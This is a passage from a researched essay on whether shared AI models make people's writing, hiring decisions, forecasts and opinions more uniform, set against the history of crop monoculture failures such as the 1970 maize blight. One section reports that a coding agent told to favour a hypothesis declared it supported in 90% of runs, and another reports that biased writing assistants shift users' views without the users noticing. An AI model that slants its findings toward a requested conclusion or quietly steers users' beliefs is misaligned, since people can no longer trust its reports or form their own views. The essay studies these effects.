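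Later studies mostly agree. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people who used AI with people who didn't. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that the AI users' work was more similar by an average of 0.334 standard deviations. If the similarity scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a random score from the AI group would be higher than a random score from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The effect is small, and publication bias does not explain it.

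Dolan (2026) explains in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that AI made people's ideas most alike when the task was fairly specific, such as improving public transport. Listing unusual uses for a paperclip left more room for variety. This is slightly worrying because the problems people bring to a chatbot at work are usually closer to the transport task. A few studies also suggest that people's ideas stay more alike on later tasks done without AI. If larger studies confirm this, people could not restore variety just by switching the assistant off for a while.

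A single similarity score can hide how writing is changing. In another story experiment, reported in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, the average number of genres per story rose as the AI did more of the creative work, from 3.45 without AI to 4.07 in the group that used it most. But the collection as a whole had fewer stories that drew on personal experience, which only the writers could have supplied, and more that were fantasy, crime or science fiction.

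### Writing style

The study of linguistic diversity by Sourati and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers over 880,000 texts. The 21–50% fall in the variance of writing complexity comes from a controlled test in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts, all written before ChatGPT's release. The rewritten texts were nearly always less varied, but the variance rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

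The researchers looked for the same effect outside the laboratory by tracking 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts month by month from 2018. Variance fell in all three collections after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among the abstracts, it had already been falling for years, but the decline became nearly three times as steep.

It is harder to show that AI caused this. Sourati and colleagues used a detection program to estimate the share of AI-written texts in each month, then tested whether past changes in that share helped to predict the variance. The changes helped to predict it for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not clearly for the news articles. The Reddit result looks fragile because the test used changes from up to 20 months earlier, although ChatGPT had been available for only 24 months, and estimated about 40 quantities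 from roughly 60 months of data. The rewriting test is better evidence, but it measures what happens when a model edits every text, and nobody knows how many writers let a model edit their work.

The models' rewriting also made texts resemble the work of a particular kind of author, not simply the average writer. Programs that guess traits from writing were less accurate on the rewritten texts and more often classified the writers as older, male and politically liberal.

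People who never use a chatbot can still pick up its wording. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development examined 740,249 hours of recordings and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", have become more common in everyday conversation. If a chatbot's influence spreads from users to the people they talk to, a study that compares users with non-users will underestimate that influence.

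### Agents that vary their methods

The evidence from scientific analysis is more reassuring. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested Claude Code and Codex, two AI agents that write and run their own programs. They had each agent investigate 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as help for the unemployed. In an earlier project, 73 teams of human researchers had studied the same question with the same data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

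Each agent's methods varied more across its 20 runs than they would if AI made research uniform. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. None of the agents' statistical models exactly matched any from the 20 human teams in the comparison. The agents and the human teams still reached similar conclusions. Two of Claude Code's 20 runs and three of Codex's found that immigration reduces support, compared with 8 of 72 human teams. Agreement between people or programs that use different methods is a reason to trust a result.

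The agents' analyses showed some signs of narrowing. Half of Claude Code's runs used the same 13 countries, compared with a quarter of the human teams, and the two agents' analyses resembled each other more than they resembled the humans'. Messeri and Crockett worried that scientists with AI tools would choose the same questions, but this experiment could not test that because somebody else had chosen the agents' question.

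Changing the instructions had a larger effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. For Codex, the share rose only from 15% to 25%. People who use the same model can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they ask for them, but this kind of variety does nothing to correct errors.

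### One vendor, many employers

Bommasani and four co-authors obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applicants using online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, the vendor trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the job from those of random people in its database. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications, which employers were then unlikely to consider. Unlike chatbots, these models were built to score the games and could do nothing else.

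Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% failed all four screenings, and of those who applied to ten, 4% failed all ten. Bommasani and co-authors compared these rates with those expected if a different, randomly chosen applicant had gone for each position. Independent decisions would produce those expected rates if applicants were interchangeable. The actual rates were higher for every number of applications.

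But applicants differ, and some would do badly with any employer. Suppose that half of them have a 20% chance of failing any given screening and the other half have a 63.6% chance, which keeps the average at 41.8%. Suppose also that every employer judges them independently.

| Positions applied to | Failed everywhere, real data | Expected if applicants are all alike | Expected if half are weaker |
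|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3% | 8% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.02% | 0.5% |

The expected figures are rough because they treat every position as equally hard to get. Differences between applicants could explain most of the excess at four positions, just as a mix of easy and hard questions can make unrelated models look alike. They explain the figure for ten positions less easily, because for 4% of people to fail ten independent screenings, some would need a very poor chance at every position.

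The system's design suggests that it was at least partly responsible. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so a bad result could count against them at every client until then. Also, 42 of the models served more than one employer, so a few people who thought they were getting a second chance received the same score again. Bommasani and colleagues also had the vendor run 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But under realistic assumptions about where people apply, applicants would need to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

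The researchers compared their results with an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 of the largest American companies. In that study, the share of applicants whom every company ignored was almost exactly what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The researchers suggest that the excess in their own data may be distinctive of centralized screening. But differences between the studies weaken the comparison. The earlier researchers deliberately made their résumés equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for the companies to agree about. The jobs were also all entry-level and in the United States, while pymetrics screened people worldwide for jobs up to director. Sarah Bana, a co-author, says in Smith's *Q&A* (2026) that the paper contains no causal evidence. A more convincing test would follow the same people as they applied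 to employers that share a vendor and to employers that use different ones.

The study gives firmer evidence that a vendor's system may put the same group at a disadvantage with many employers, a danger that Peng and Garg left out of their model. At about 11% of the positions with enough data, the models passed Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. The vendor had seen no such gap because it had pooled the results for all its positions, so advantages in some jobs hid disadvantages in others.

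### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Forecasts are a good way to study beliefs because they can eventually be checked against what happened. Spiro gave three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 568 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74 to 0.82 (0.77 on average), compared with a human range of 0.1 to 0.3. These figures are less alarming than they look, because correlations of this kind are high even for forecasters who have nothing in common.

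The reason is the way Spiro defines an error, as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose two people make unrelated forecasts and know nothing about the questions. Each person's forecasts have a variance of 0.04, which means they typically lie about 20 percentage points from their average. If half the questions resolve yes, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. Each person's errors then have a variance of 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. Both people subtract the same outcomes, so their errors have a covariance of 0.25, and the correlation is

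0.25/0.29 = 0.86

This is higher than the correlation between Spiro's models, although the two people share nothing except the questions.

Better-informed forecasters' errors also correlate, even when their noise is independent. Suppose each forecaster gives an average probability of 65% to events that happen and 35% to events that don't, with independent noise of variance 0.04. Their average squared error is 0.35² + 0.04 = 0.1625, within the range of 0.161 to 0.183 for Spiro's models. The correlation between their errors is 0.1225/0.1625, or about 0.75. So independent forecasters about as accurate as these models could have produced nearly the same correlation. Other studies give better evidence that models share errors.

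Spiro then looked for signs that the models had influenced people. On 179 questions, forecasting had begun before ChatGPT's release and continued afterwards, so Spiro could compare the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved in the models' direction, but the models were often right, and people might have moved toward the truth without them. Spiro therefore estimated both influences together:

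change in the crowd's forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − old forecast)

The key coefficient is β₂, the share of the distance to the models' forecast that the crowd covered for reasons other than the truth. Spiro estimated it at 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. By this estimate, if the models were 40 points above the crowd, the crowd moved about 1 point toward them for those reasons, though the data are compatible with a range from about 1 point away to about 3 points toward.

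Spiro therefore detected no transfer, but the study had little chance of detecting it. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would find it only 23% of the time, and Spiro calculates that about 500 questions would be needed. The timing is an even bigger problem, because ChatGPT had been out for only two or three months at the second measurement, and the study represents its influence with forecasts from models that did not exist yet. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to AI, because the crowd's average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the best model.

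Spiro also compared the topics on which people and models went wrong. Across five subject areas, the crowd's average errors had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro infers that models learned their biases from people, so the danger is less that they will introduce new errors than that they will confirm old ones. This is plausible, but with only five areas, and only 16 technology questions before ChatGPT and 8 after, a change this large could easily be due to chance. If Spiro is right, people had less independence to lose than those who warn about its loss usually assume, but a biased forecaster who asks a model for a second opinion will get the same bias back.

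### Experiments that change opinions

People's opinions shift when researchers give them an AI system that takes a side. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote about a public issue while an AI assistant suggested biased completions for their sentences, and in a survey afterwards their attitudes had moved toward the assistant's position. The issues included standardized tests, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants mostly did not notice the bias or the change in their own views, and Scientific American reports that warning them before or after the task did not help.

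*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant may still have influenced them because they spent their time judging its ideas and did not get to others. Minority knowledge could be overlooked in the same way, since people can't weigh an idea that neither they nor the assistant has brought up.

Some people see AI's opinions without asking for them. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results about disputed issues. Those who saw an AI summary ended up closer to its position than those who saw none, and the effect on attitudes was stronger when the summary was at the top of the page. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that after people read an AI's response, the share of their answers that matched its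 stance rose by 16.7 percentage points on factual claims and 15.2 on matters of opinion.

A shift of that size makes people agree with each other only slightly more often. If half of them agree with the AI on a yes-or-no question at first, two people picked at random agree with each other 50% of the time. If another 15% of people switch to the AI's answer, bringing the total to 65%, two people agree 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). The effect would grow if people asked again and shifted further each time, but one-off experiments can't show whether they would.

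Persuasion by AI also makes opinions converge only if it pushes everyone in the same direction. In most of these experiments the researchers decided which side the AI took, while an ordinary chatbot may follow the user's lead, as Claude Code did when its instructions favoured one conclusion. AI can also make opinions more similar without pushing people towards a side. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people prepared for a group discussion by using an AI tool that helped them reflect, static material or neither. The gap between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank most among those who had used the AI, although on average their opinions moved in the same direction as everyone else's. The AI users may have understood each other better, or they may have prepared with the same few arguments.

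In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), small groups discussed controversial political issues while an AI suggested messages, and participants could switch groups between rounds. Some kinds of AI help made people less likely to end up in groups that already agreed with them. An assistant that keeps a disagreement polite could expose its users to more opinions, even if it makes their messages sound more alike.

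People may also stop trusting the models. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which argued for the view most economists hold. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had first told participants that its training data leaned toward the opposing party. General warnings had failed in the writing experiments, so suspecting partisanship may protect people better than being told to be careful. But it would also make them resist correct answers, and in this experiment ChatGPT was defending the expert consensus.

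### What a field study would need to measure

None of this shows whether months of ordinary use make people wrong about the same things. The WildChat analysis examined what people typed, not what they came to believe. Spiro recommends forecasting in real time, studying less expert people and assigning AI help at random.

A field experiment could do all this with everyday questions. Researchers would assign several thousand ordinary people to assistant A, assistant B or no assistant for six months. With permission, they would collect the questions people asked, have experts check the assistants' answers and pick out the questions that only one assistant got wrong. At the end, everyone would answer these questions without help. If A's users made A's mistakes more often than B's users did, the assistant would be the likely cause, because both groups would answer the same questions. The third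 group would show how often people make those mistakes without an assistant.

If 20% of people would hold a mistaken belief anyway and the assistant raised that to 25%, such a study would need only about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Assigning whole workplaces or towns rather than individuals would be better, because users pass on what they read to people in other groups, but it would require more participants.

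The researchers would also have to measure accuracy, since a shared assistant can make people's answers both more similar and more accurate. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and Karger (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and access to an AI assistant. Two versions of the assistant improved accuracy by 24–28% compared with a less capable model that gave no specific forecasts, although they had designed one of the two to be overconfident. Suppose a 28% improvement means that the error variance of each person's forecasts falls by 28%, and that the correlation between two people's errors was initially 0.2. The average forecast of a very large crowd would then improve only if the correlation stayed below about 0.28 (0.2/0.72). Six questions are too few to tell whether the correlation stayed that low.

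## What happened when crops became uniform

Farmers have grown uniform crops on a large scale for about a century, and some of those crops have failed. People most often cite the southern corn leaf blight of 1970. The US maize harvest fell about 15% short that year, mainly because most of the country's hybrids shared a gene that made them vulnerable to the disease.

### One gene in many hybrids

To produce hybrid maize seed, a company plants two inbred lines side by side so that pollen from one fertilizes the other. Each plant has tassels that shed pollen at the top and ears lower down, so it can also fertilize itself. Companies used to prevent this by paying workers to pull the tassels off every plant in the seed-bearing rows.

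Texas male-sterile cytoplasm made this work unnecessary. Cytoplasm is the material around a cell's nucleus, and plants with the Texas type produce no working pollen. The hybrid's other parent supplied a gene that restored fertility, so the plants in farmers' fields could still pollinate each other. Shike's *When the Corn Died* explains that companies preferred the Texas type to other sources of sterility because it stayed reliable in hot weather. By 1970, 85 to 90% of American maize contained it, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*.

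The sterility comes from a gene in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Maize inherits mitochondria only from the seed-bearing parent, so all hybrids with a Texas-type mother had this gene, however much they differed otherwise. If two of these hybrids differed at 400 of 1,000 genes in the nucleus, counting the shared mitochondrial gene would lower the share of genes that differ from 40% to 39.96%. A breeder would still call the hybrids diverse, even though one disease could kill both.

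The fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight had been in the United States since at least the 1920s and had done little damage, but a new form, race T, made a poison called T-toxin. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* (Condon, Leng and colleagues, 2013) describes the chance genetic changes in both the fungus and the maize. Race T has over a million letters of DNA that the older race lacks, including the genes for the toxin. The maize gene *T-urf13* is a patchwork of pieces from other genes. The toxin acts on the protein that this gene produces and makes the mitochondria leak, which starves the cell of energy. Maize with normal cytoplasm does not have the protein.

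Haridas, González and colleagues (2023) found in *T-Toxin Virulence Genes* that race T strains from different places had the toxin genes in the same arrangement, which suggests that the race arose only once. A single new fungus could therefore attack about 46 million acres of American maize.

### The warnings

According to *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017), the new race was discovered in the Philippines in 1961. Two plant breeders there reported in 1962 and 1965 that the blight was severely damaging hybrids with Texas cytoplasm, whose parent lines came from the United States. *Altered Harvest* (Doyle, 1985), a book hostile to the seed industry, describes what American scientists did next. In 1963 Arthur Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, tested the same lines with both types of cytoplasm. He found no difference and did not publish the result. In 1965 Donald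 Duvick of Pioneer, the largest hybrid maize seed company, suggested that conditions in the Philippines had weakened the plants.

Hooker's test was a sensible response, but he did not have race T, so he could only show that Texas cytoplasm was safe from the strains he used.

A clearer warning came from Wisconsin, where a different fungus caused an outbreak of yellow leaf blight in 1968. Plant pathologist Gayle Worf recounts it in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025). He and his colleague Deane Arny planted inbred lines that were identical except for their cytoplasm, and only those with the Texas type were susceptible. That autumn, Worf advised seed producers to return to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites. The chief distributor of inbred seed stood up and asked, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" Worf wrote this account about fifty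 years later and it reflects well on him, but he and Arny published their findings in 1970.

According to Doyle, at least one company, Funk Brothers, noticed by 1968 that the popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable and went back to an older kind. The rest of the industry had until the spring of 1969 to do the same, because companies grew the seed for 1970 that summer. When Hooker recognized the new blight that autumn, the seed was already in storage.

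More general warnings did not help much. Iowa State University published Browning (1969), *Disease Consequences of Intensive and Extensive Culture of Field Crops*, in December 1969, two months before the blight appeared in Florida. Browning worried that Corn Belt farmers were growing fewer species and more uniform hybrids. But he also called maize notably free of widespread epidemics, and he did not mention cytoplasm in his introduction.

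### From Florida to Ontario

The blight appeared in southern Florida in February 1970 and spread through the southeastern states by June. Moist winds carried its spores to Kentucky, Illinois, Indiana and Ohio, and by late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario. In warm, wet weather the fungus could produce a new generation every ten days, or eighteen between mid-February and mid-August. If each infection had caused only three more, a single infection would have led to 387 million in the eighteenth generation.

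The national loss to blight in 1970 is uncertain because the estimates also include damage from weather. Bauer reports that the government forecast 83.1 bushels an acre in July and put the harvest at 71.7 in December, a drop of 14%. Total production was about 700 million bushels, or 15%, below the forecast of 4.8 billion. Both figures include damage from drought in some areas. A contributor to the blog agro.biodiver.se predicted each county's 1970 yield from its 1950 to 1969 yields and also found that the country produced about 15% less than expected, but this method doesn't separate blight from weather either.

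Losses varied widely by region. In the county analysis, yields in Georgia and the parts of Florida with data were roughly 40–50% below expectations. The southern Corn Belt also had heavy losses, and Illinois may have lost a quarter of its crop. Farther north and west, yields were normal or good. Drought had slowed the fungus in the western Corn Belt, so the loss could have been much larger in a wetter year.

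### Why nobody starved

Traders panicked in mid-August, when some estimates suggested that half the crop might fail. They bought and sold a record 193 million bushels in one day at the Chicago Board of Trade. The eventual shortfall was larger than the roughly 600 million bushels the United States exported each year, but the country had surplus maize from earlier harvests and other grains to feed to animals. The government opened its reserves within days of the panic, and food prices rose only slightly. Doyle thinks the reserves could probably have covered two very bad years.

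The reserves did less for individual farmers. Some lost nearly everything they had planted, and groups of farmers sued the seed companies, claiming the companies had known about the danger.

Sidik notes in *Next pandemic could strike crops, not people* that the blight destroyed more calories than the potato disease behind Ireland's Great Famine. Yet hardly anyone in the United States went hungry, because Americans fed much of their maize to livestock and had plenty of other food. Doyle quotes the biologist Garrison Wilkes, who warned that such a failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from maize.

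### Recovery, with help from the weather

Once scientists understood the cause, the remedy was clear. Breeders still had lines with normal cytoplasm, so companies could produce resistant seed by going back to pulling tassels. They grew extra seed over the winter in places such as Hawaii and Mexico, but in 1971 there was still only enough fully resistant seed for about 23% of the crop. Many farmers planted blends of resistant and susceptible seed, some paid two or three times the normal price on a black market, and thieves hijacked at least one truckload of seed.

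The fungus survived the winter in the Corn Belt and appeared earlier than in 1970. By late August 1971 about 55% of the region's maize acreage had slight or mild infections, but only about 5% had severe ones. Bauer attributes the low severity mainly to the weather. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant early, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July slowed the fungus until most of the crop was nearly mature. The country had its highest yields on record. By 1972 there was enough resistant seed for everyone.

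South African breeders also stopped using Texas cytoplasm after an outbreak in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal pathogens*.

### A mistake or bad luck?

Bruns draws the usual lesson, that seed producers should never again make a crop so uniform. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) rejects the idea that breeders and seed companies made a grievous error. It describes the epidemic as an unusual and unlucky result of a useful advance in seed production, and credits public research for ending it so quickly. Pataky had earlier told Shike that the blight taught the industry that "without diversity, we are vulnerable". The two positions are compatible, since an epidemic can be hard to foresee and still do more damage because a crop is uniform.

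The appearance of race T was unlucky, but luck is a weaker explanation for the industry's response to the warnings. Companies could reasonably discount the Philippine reports after Hooker's test. The Wisconsin experiment was harder to dismiss because it compared plants that were identical except for their cytoplasm and found a clear result in an American field. It concerned a different fungus, but it showed that Texas cytoplasm could make maize more vulnerable to disease.

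A failure that is unlikely in any one crop can be very likely somewhere in agriculture as a whole. Suppose 20 crops each depend on one shared component, and each component has an independent 1% chance of failing in any year. The chance that at least one fails within ten years is 87%. A government could prepare for a failure even though nobody could predict which crop it would affect.

Hybrids gave farmers much larger harvests, but companies could make hybrids without Texas cytoplasm, which only saved the labour of detasselling. Hybrid seed cost an average of $13.70 a bushel in 1969, and a bushel planted roughly four acres, so seed cost about $3.40 an acre. In October 1970 Funk Brothers raised the price of its new hybrid seed by 17%. If detasselling had raised all seed prices by the same percentage, farmers would have paid about 58 cents more an acre each year. The 1970 shortfall was about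 11 bushels an acre, worth around $16 if the commonly cited loss of $1 billion is right. Farmers would have needed about 28 years of savings to recover that loss, but companies had used Texas cytoplasm widely for only about ten. This estimate is rough, partly because drought caused some of the shortfall, but it suggests that Texas cytoplasm cost farmers more than it saved them.

### The report of 1972

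In 1972 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops*. It compared American maize plants to identical twins and warned that most other major crops were also uniform and vulnerable. In 1969 two varieties covered 96% of the land planted with peas, and four covered 65% of the rice land. Hybrids containing six inbred lines covered 71% of the maize land. The report attributed this uniformity to economic and legal pressures, such as food companies' preference for one kind of crop.

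The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) reports that by 1980 the six most popular inbred lines accounted for only 43% of the land under hybrid maize, and that the number of wheat varieties grown in the United States rose from 263 in 1969 to 429 in 1984. It also reports that crops in many developing countries became more uniform as farmers adopted a few high-yielding varieties. One variety, Sonalika, occupied 67% of the wheat land in Bangladesh and 30% in India. Experts stopped recommending Sonalika because it was susceptible to a rust disease, but Indian farmers kept planting it, partly because it ripened early.

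The American figures are less reassuring than they seem because many maize hybrids with different names still had closely related parents. A comparison of 138 commercial hybrids sold in 1986 with those used in 1981 found no increase in diversity. Counting popular lines would also not have revealed the danger in 1970. The blight could have spread just as far through sixty inbred lines as through six if companies had given them all Texas cytoplasm.

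In a 1981 survey, only 5% of maize breeders called genetic vulnerability a serious problem in their crop. The breeders relied on replacing varieties regularly, watching for new diseases, and keeping many advanced lines in reserve. They expected to produce resistant varieties fast enough to prevent large losses. This strategy can work even if the fields remain fairly uniform, but someone has to notice a disease early and companies have to act on the warning.

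Adams, one of the contributors to the 1972 report, compared dry bean varieties on 36 traits and combined the results with the area planted with each. In 1977 he concluded that pinto beans were at the highest risk of an epidemic, especially in Colorado and Wyoming. Most growers were still planting susceptible varieties when a rust fungus struck there in 1981 and 1982 and cut yields by 25–50%. Several years later, susceptible varieties still covered 40% of the pinto land in Colorado and neighbouring areas, although breeders had begun to release resistant ones. The forecast was impressive, but one success does not show how often such forecasts are right. It also did little to change what farmers planted.

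### Would more kinds of potato have saved Ireland?

The potato blight that reached Ireland in 1845 destroyed about a third of that year's crop and most of the next. About a million people died, and more than a million emigrated. Popular accounts often blame the Lumper, a high-yielding potato that the poor grew widely. Farmers grow potatoes from pieces of tuber, so all Lumpers were nearly identical genetically.

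But Irish farmers also grew other potatoes, and none of the common varieties could withstand the blight. Planting more of the others would have made little difference, because diversity protects a crop from a disease only if some of the plants can resist it. The National Research Council lists the Irish epidemic among those that began when a disease reached a place where the crop had developed without it. In such places, farmers and breeders have had no chance to select resistant plants. American chestnut trees were genetically varied, but an imported fungus nearly wiped them out because almost none could resist it.

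Partly resistant potatoes and effective fungicides reached Irish farms only decades after the famine. Breeders later found resistance genes in wild potatoes, but some varieties they bred with these genes failed when new races of the blight appeared.

Comparisons with other countries show how much poverty and dependence on one food contributed to the Irish famine. The historians Eric Vanhaute, Richard Paping and Cormac Ó Gráda found that Belgium and the Netherlands lost larger shares of their potatoes than Ireland did in 1845. Deaths there were in the tens of thousands. People in those countries ate more grain and had more ways to earn money. Ireland's potato losses were also worse in 1846. About three million of Ireland's roughly 8.5 million people ate little besides potatoes, so a second staple food would have protected them better than more varieties of potato.

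Government policy also affected how many people died. In the summer of 1847, public soup kitchens fed about three million people a day. The government then closed them and funded most relief through local Irish taxes, although the poorest districts could raise the least. It also denied aid to families that kept more than a quarter of an acre of land. Merchants continued to export grain during the famine, and historians disagree about how many lives an export ban would have saved. The lost potatoes far exceeded the exported grain, but keeping the grain in the country could have helped in the winter of 1846–47, before large shipments of maize arrived.

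### Two bananas

The banana trade is a clearer case of harm from uniformity. Until the middle of the twentieth century, most exported bananas were one variety, Gros Michel. Edible bananas have no working seeds, so growers replant shoots from existing plants, and a plantation consists of near-identical copies. Panama disease, which is caused by a soil fungus, spread through Gros Michel plantations in Central America from the late nineteenth century.

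Banana companies responded for decades by abandoning infected land and clearing new forest. They knew of resistant bananas but were reluctant to switch, because Gros Michel had a tough skin and travelled well in whole bunches. In the 1950s and 1960s they replaced it with Cavendish, which resists the form of the fungus that attacked Gros Michel. Cavendish bruises more easily, so the companies had to start packing bananas in boxes.

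Banana growers had replaced one uniform crop, Gros Michel, with another, Cavendish, which now supplies nearly all exported bananas and roughly half of the world's banana harvest. Tropical Race 4, a form of the fungus that causes Panama disease, kills Cavendish as well. It damaged plantations in Southeast Asia in the 1990s, reached Colombia in 2019 and Peru in 2021, and had appeared in Venezuela by 2023. The fungus can survive in soil for decades, and no fungicide reliably removes it.

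Tropical Race 4 is a serious danger, but it spreads slowly. The National Research Council notes that a new race of a soil fungus may stay in one area for decades, whereas wind can carry the spores of a leaf disease across a continent in a season. Growers can slow Tropical Race 4 by fencing off infected plots and cleaning boots and machinery. Taiwanese researchers have selected Cavendish plants with partial resistance, and in 2024 Australian regulators approved a genetically modified Cavendish with a resistance gene from a wild banana. A resistant replacement still has to yield well, survive shipping and appeal to shoppers. Exporters have no equivalent of the normal maize lines that seed companies could return to in 1971.

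### What made recovery fast or slow

| Crop | Shared weakness | Warning | Loss | Substitute | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US maize, 1970 | One mitochondrial gene | Philippine reports, Wisconsin experiment | About 15% of one harvest | Same lines with normal cytoplasm | 1–2 years |
| Pinto beans, 1981–82 | Susceptibility to rust | Forecast in 1977 | 25–50% of yields in the worst-hit region | Resistant varieties still to be bred | Several years, incomplete |
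| Irish potatoes, 1845 | No resistance in common varieties | A few weeks, from outbreaks in Belgium | A third of the crop, then most of it | None | Decades |
| Gros Michel bananas | Susceptibility to Panama disease | Decades of visible spread | Its place as the main export banana | Cavendish, with new packing | Over a decade of replanting |
| Cavendish bananas | Susceptibility to Tropical Race 4 | Outbreaks since the 1990s | Heavy on infected farms | Partly resistant or newly approved types | Not yet |

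Maize recovered fastest, even though 85 to 90% of the crop had the same weakness, because a good substitute already existed and companies could multiply it in a year or two, whereas the Irish had nothing to switch to. Long warnings helped less than one might expect, since bean growers and banana companies both kept growing the susceptible varieties while they were still profitable.

### Counting only the failures

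These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often uniform crops fail. In agro.biodiver.se's *Blight is right*, one reader describes showing an audience about 70 years of American maize yields without the dates and asking them to find the blight year. Nobody could, and the 1988 drought and 1993 floods stand out more. Another reader asks whether the 1970 blight is the only well-known event of its kind in recent history, and whether existing diversity might therefore be enough.

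In a less famous case, breeders in the 1940s gave American oats a gene called *Pc-2* to protect them from crown rust. As Condon and colleagues recount, the same gene made all these oats vulnerable to a toxin produced by a relative of the maize blight fungus, and the fungus destroyed oats in 20 states. Two such failures in about 25 years suggest that the maize blight was not a freak event, but many other uniform crops had no comparable disaster. Peas, for example, have had no famous blight, even though two varieties occupied 96% of the crop's land.

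Famous disasters can also lead people to underestimate the cost of uniformity, because some of that cost is routine spending, as Weitzman expected. Growers spray fungicides, and breeders replace vulnerable varieties before they fail. A successful variety typically stays in wide use for only about seven years. Some are replaced because higher-yielding varieties become available and others because of disease, and only those replaced because of disease belong in an estimate of the risk.

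A fairer estimate would start with every variety or shared component that ever covered, say, a third of a crop's land. Researchers would then count those that failed suddenly and those that breeders replaced in time, and work out what the replacements cost. This would be hard for American crops, because by 1993 the Department of Agriculture had stopped tracking how much land each variety covered.

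## Whether the comparison between crops and models holds

The history of uniform crops is a useful guide to AI only if AI models resemble crops in the ways that determined how severe crop failures were. Hedden and Raghavan warn against condemning shared algorithms based on "a quick analogy with agriculture". One way to test the analogy is to ask what in AI corresponds to each part of the crop case.

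| In farming | In AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Everyone who relies on models' answers | Loosely, since people can compare answers |
| Variety | One version of a model | Closely, since all copies are identical |
| Shared gene | Training data, tuning methods or parts that several models have in common | Closely, but the shared part is harder to find |
| Pathogen | A question or event that exposes a fault, or a person who exploits it | Poorly for ordinary errors, better for attacks |
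| Harvest | Beliefs, decisions and work based on the answers | Loosely, since people can correct many of them later |
| Seed store | Older models, original texts and people with other knowledge | Loosely, since copying a model uses up none of these |

### Different labels, same weakness

The comparison between crops and models holds best for the shared gene. Farmers in 1970 could choose among many maize hybrids, but most contained Texas cytoplasm. AI users can likewise choose among companies and still get the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou warn that counting companies or model families can overstate the diversity of a group of models. They recommend measuring how similarly the models behave and checking whether that measure predicts shared failures.

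The same problem affects programs written by AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs that five coding agents had written using 23 models. Many of the programs failed together. In another study, Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs by majority vote and got less than half the improvement that independent programs would have given. Still, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that Hatton found useful gains from combining programs whose failures were not independent.

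Seed companies knew which hybrids contained Texas cytoplasm, so they knew what to replace once scientists found the cause. It is much harder to tell whether two AI models learned the same mistake from the same text.

### The argument over Windows

Computer security experts applied the crop analogy to software in 2003, when nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, could spread quickly because almost all these computers had the same flaws. Spare computers offered no protection because they had those flaws too. The report proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. A trade association that had long warned about Microsoft's dominance published the report.

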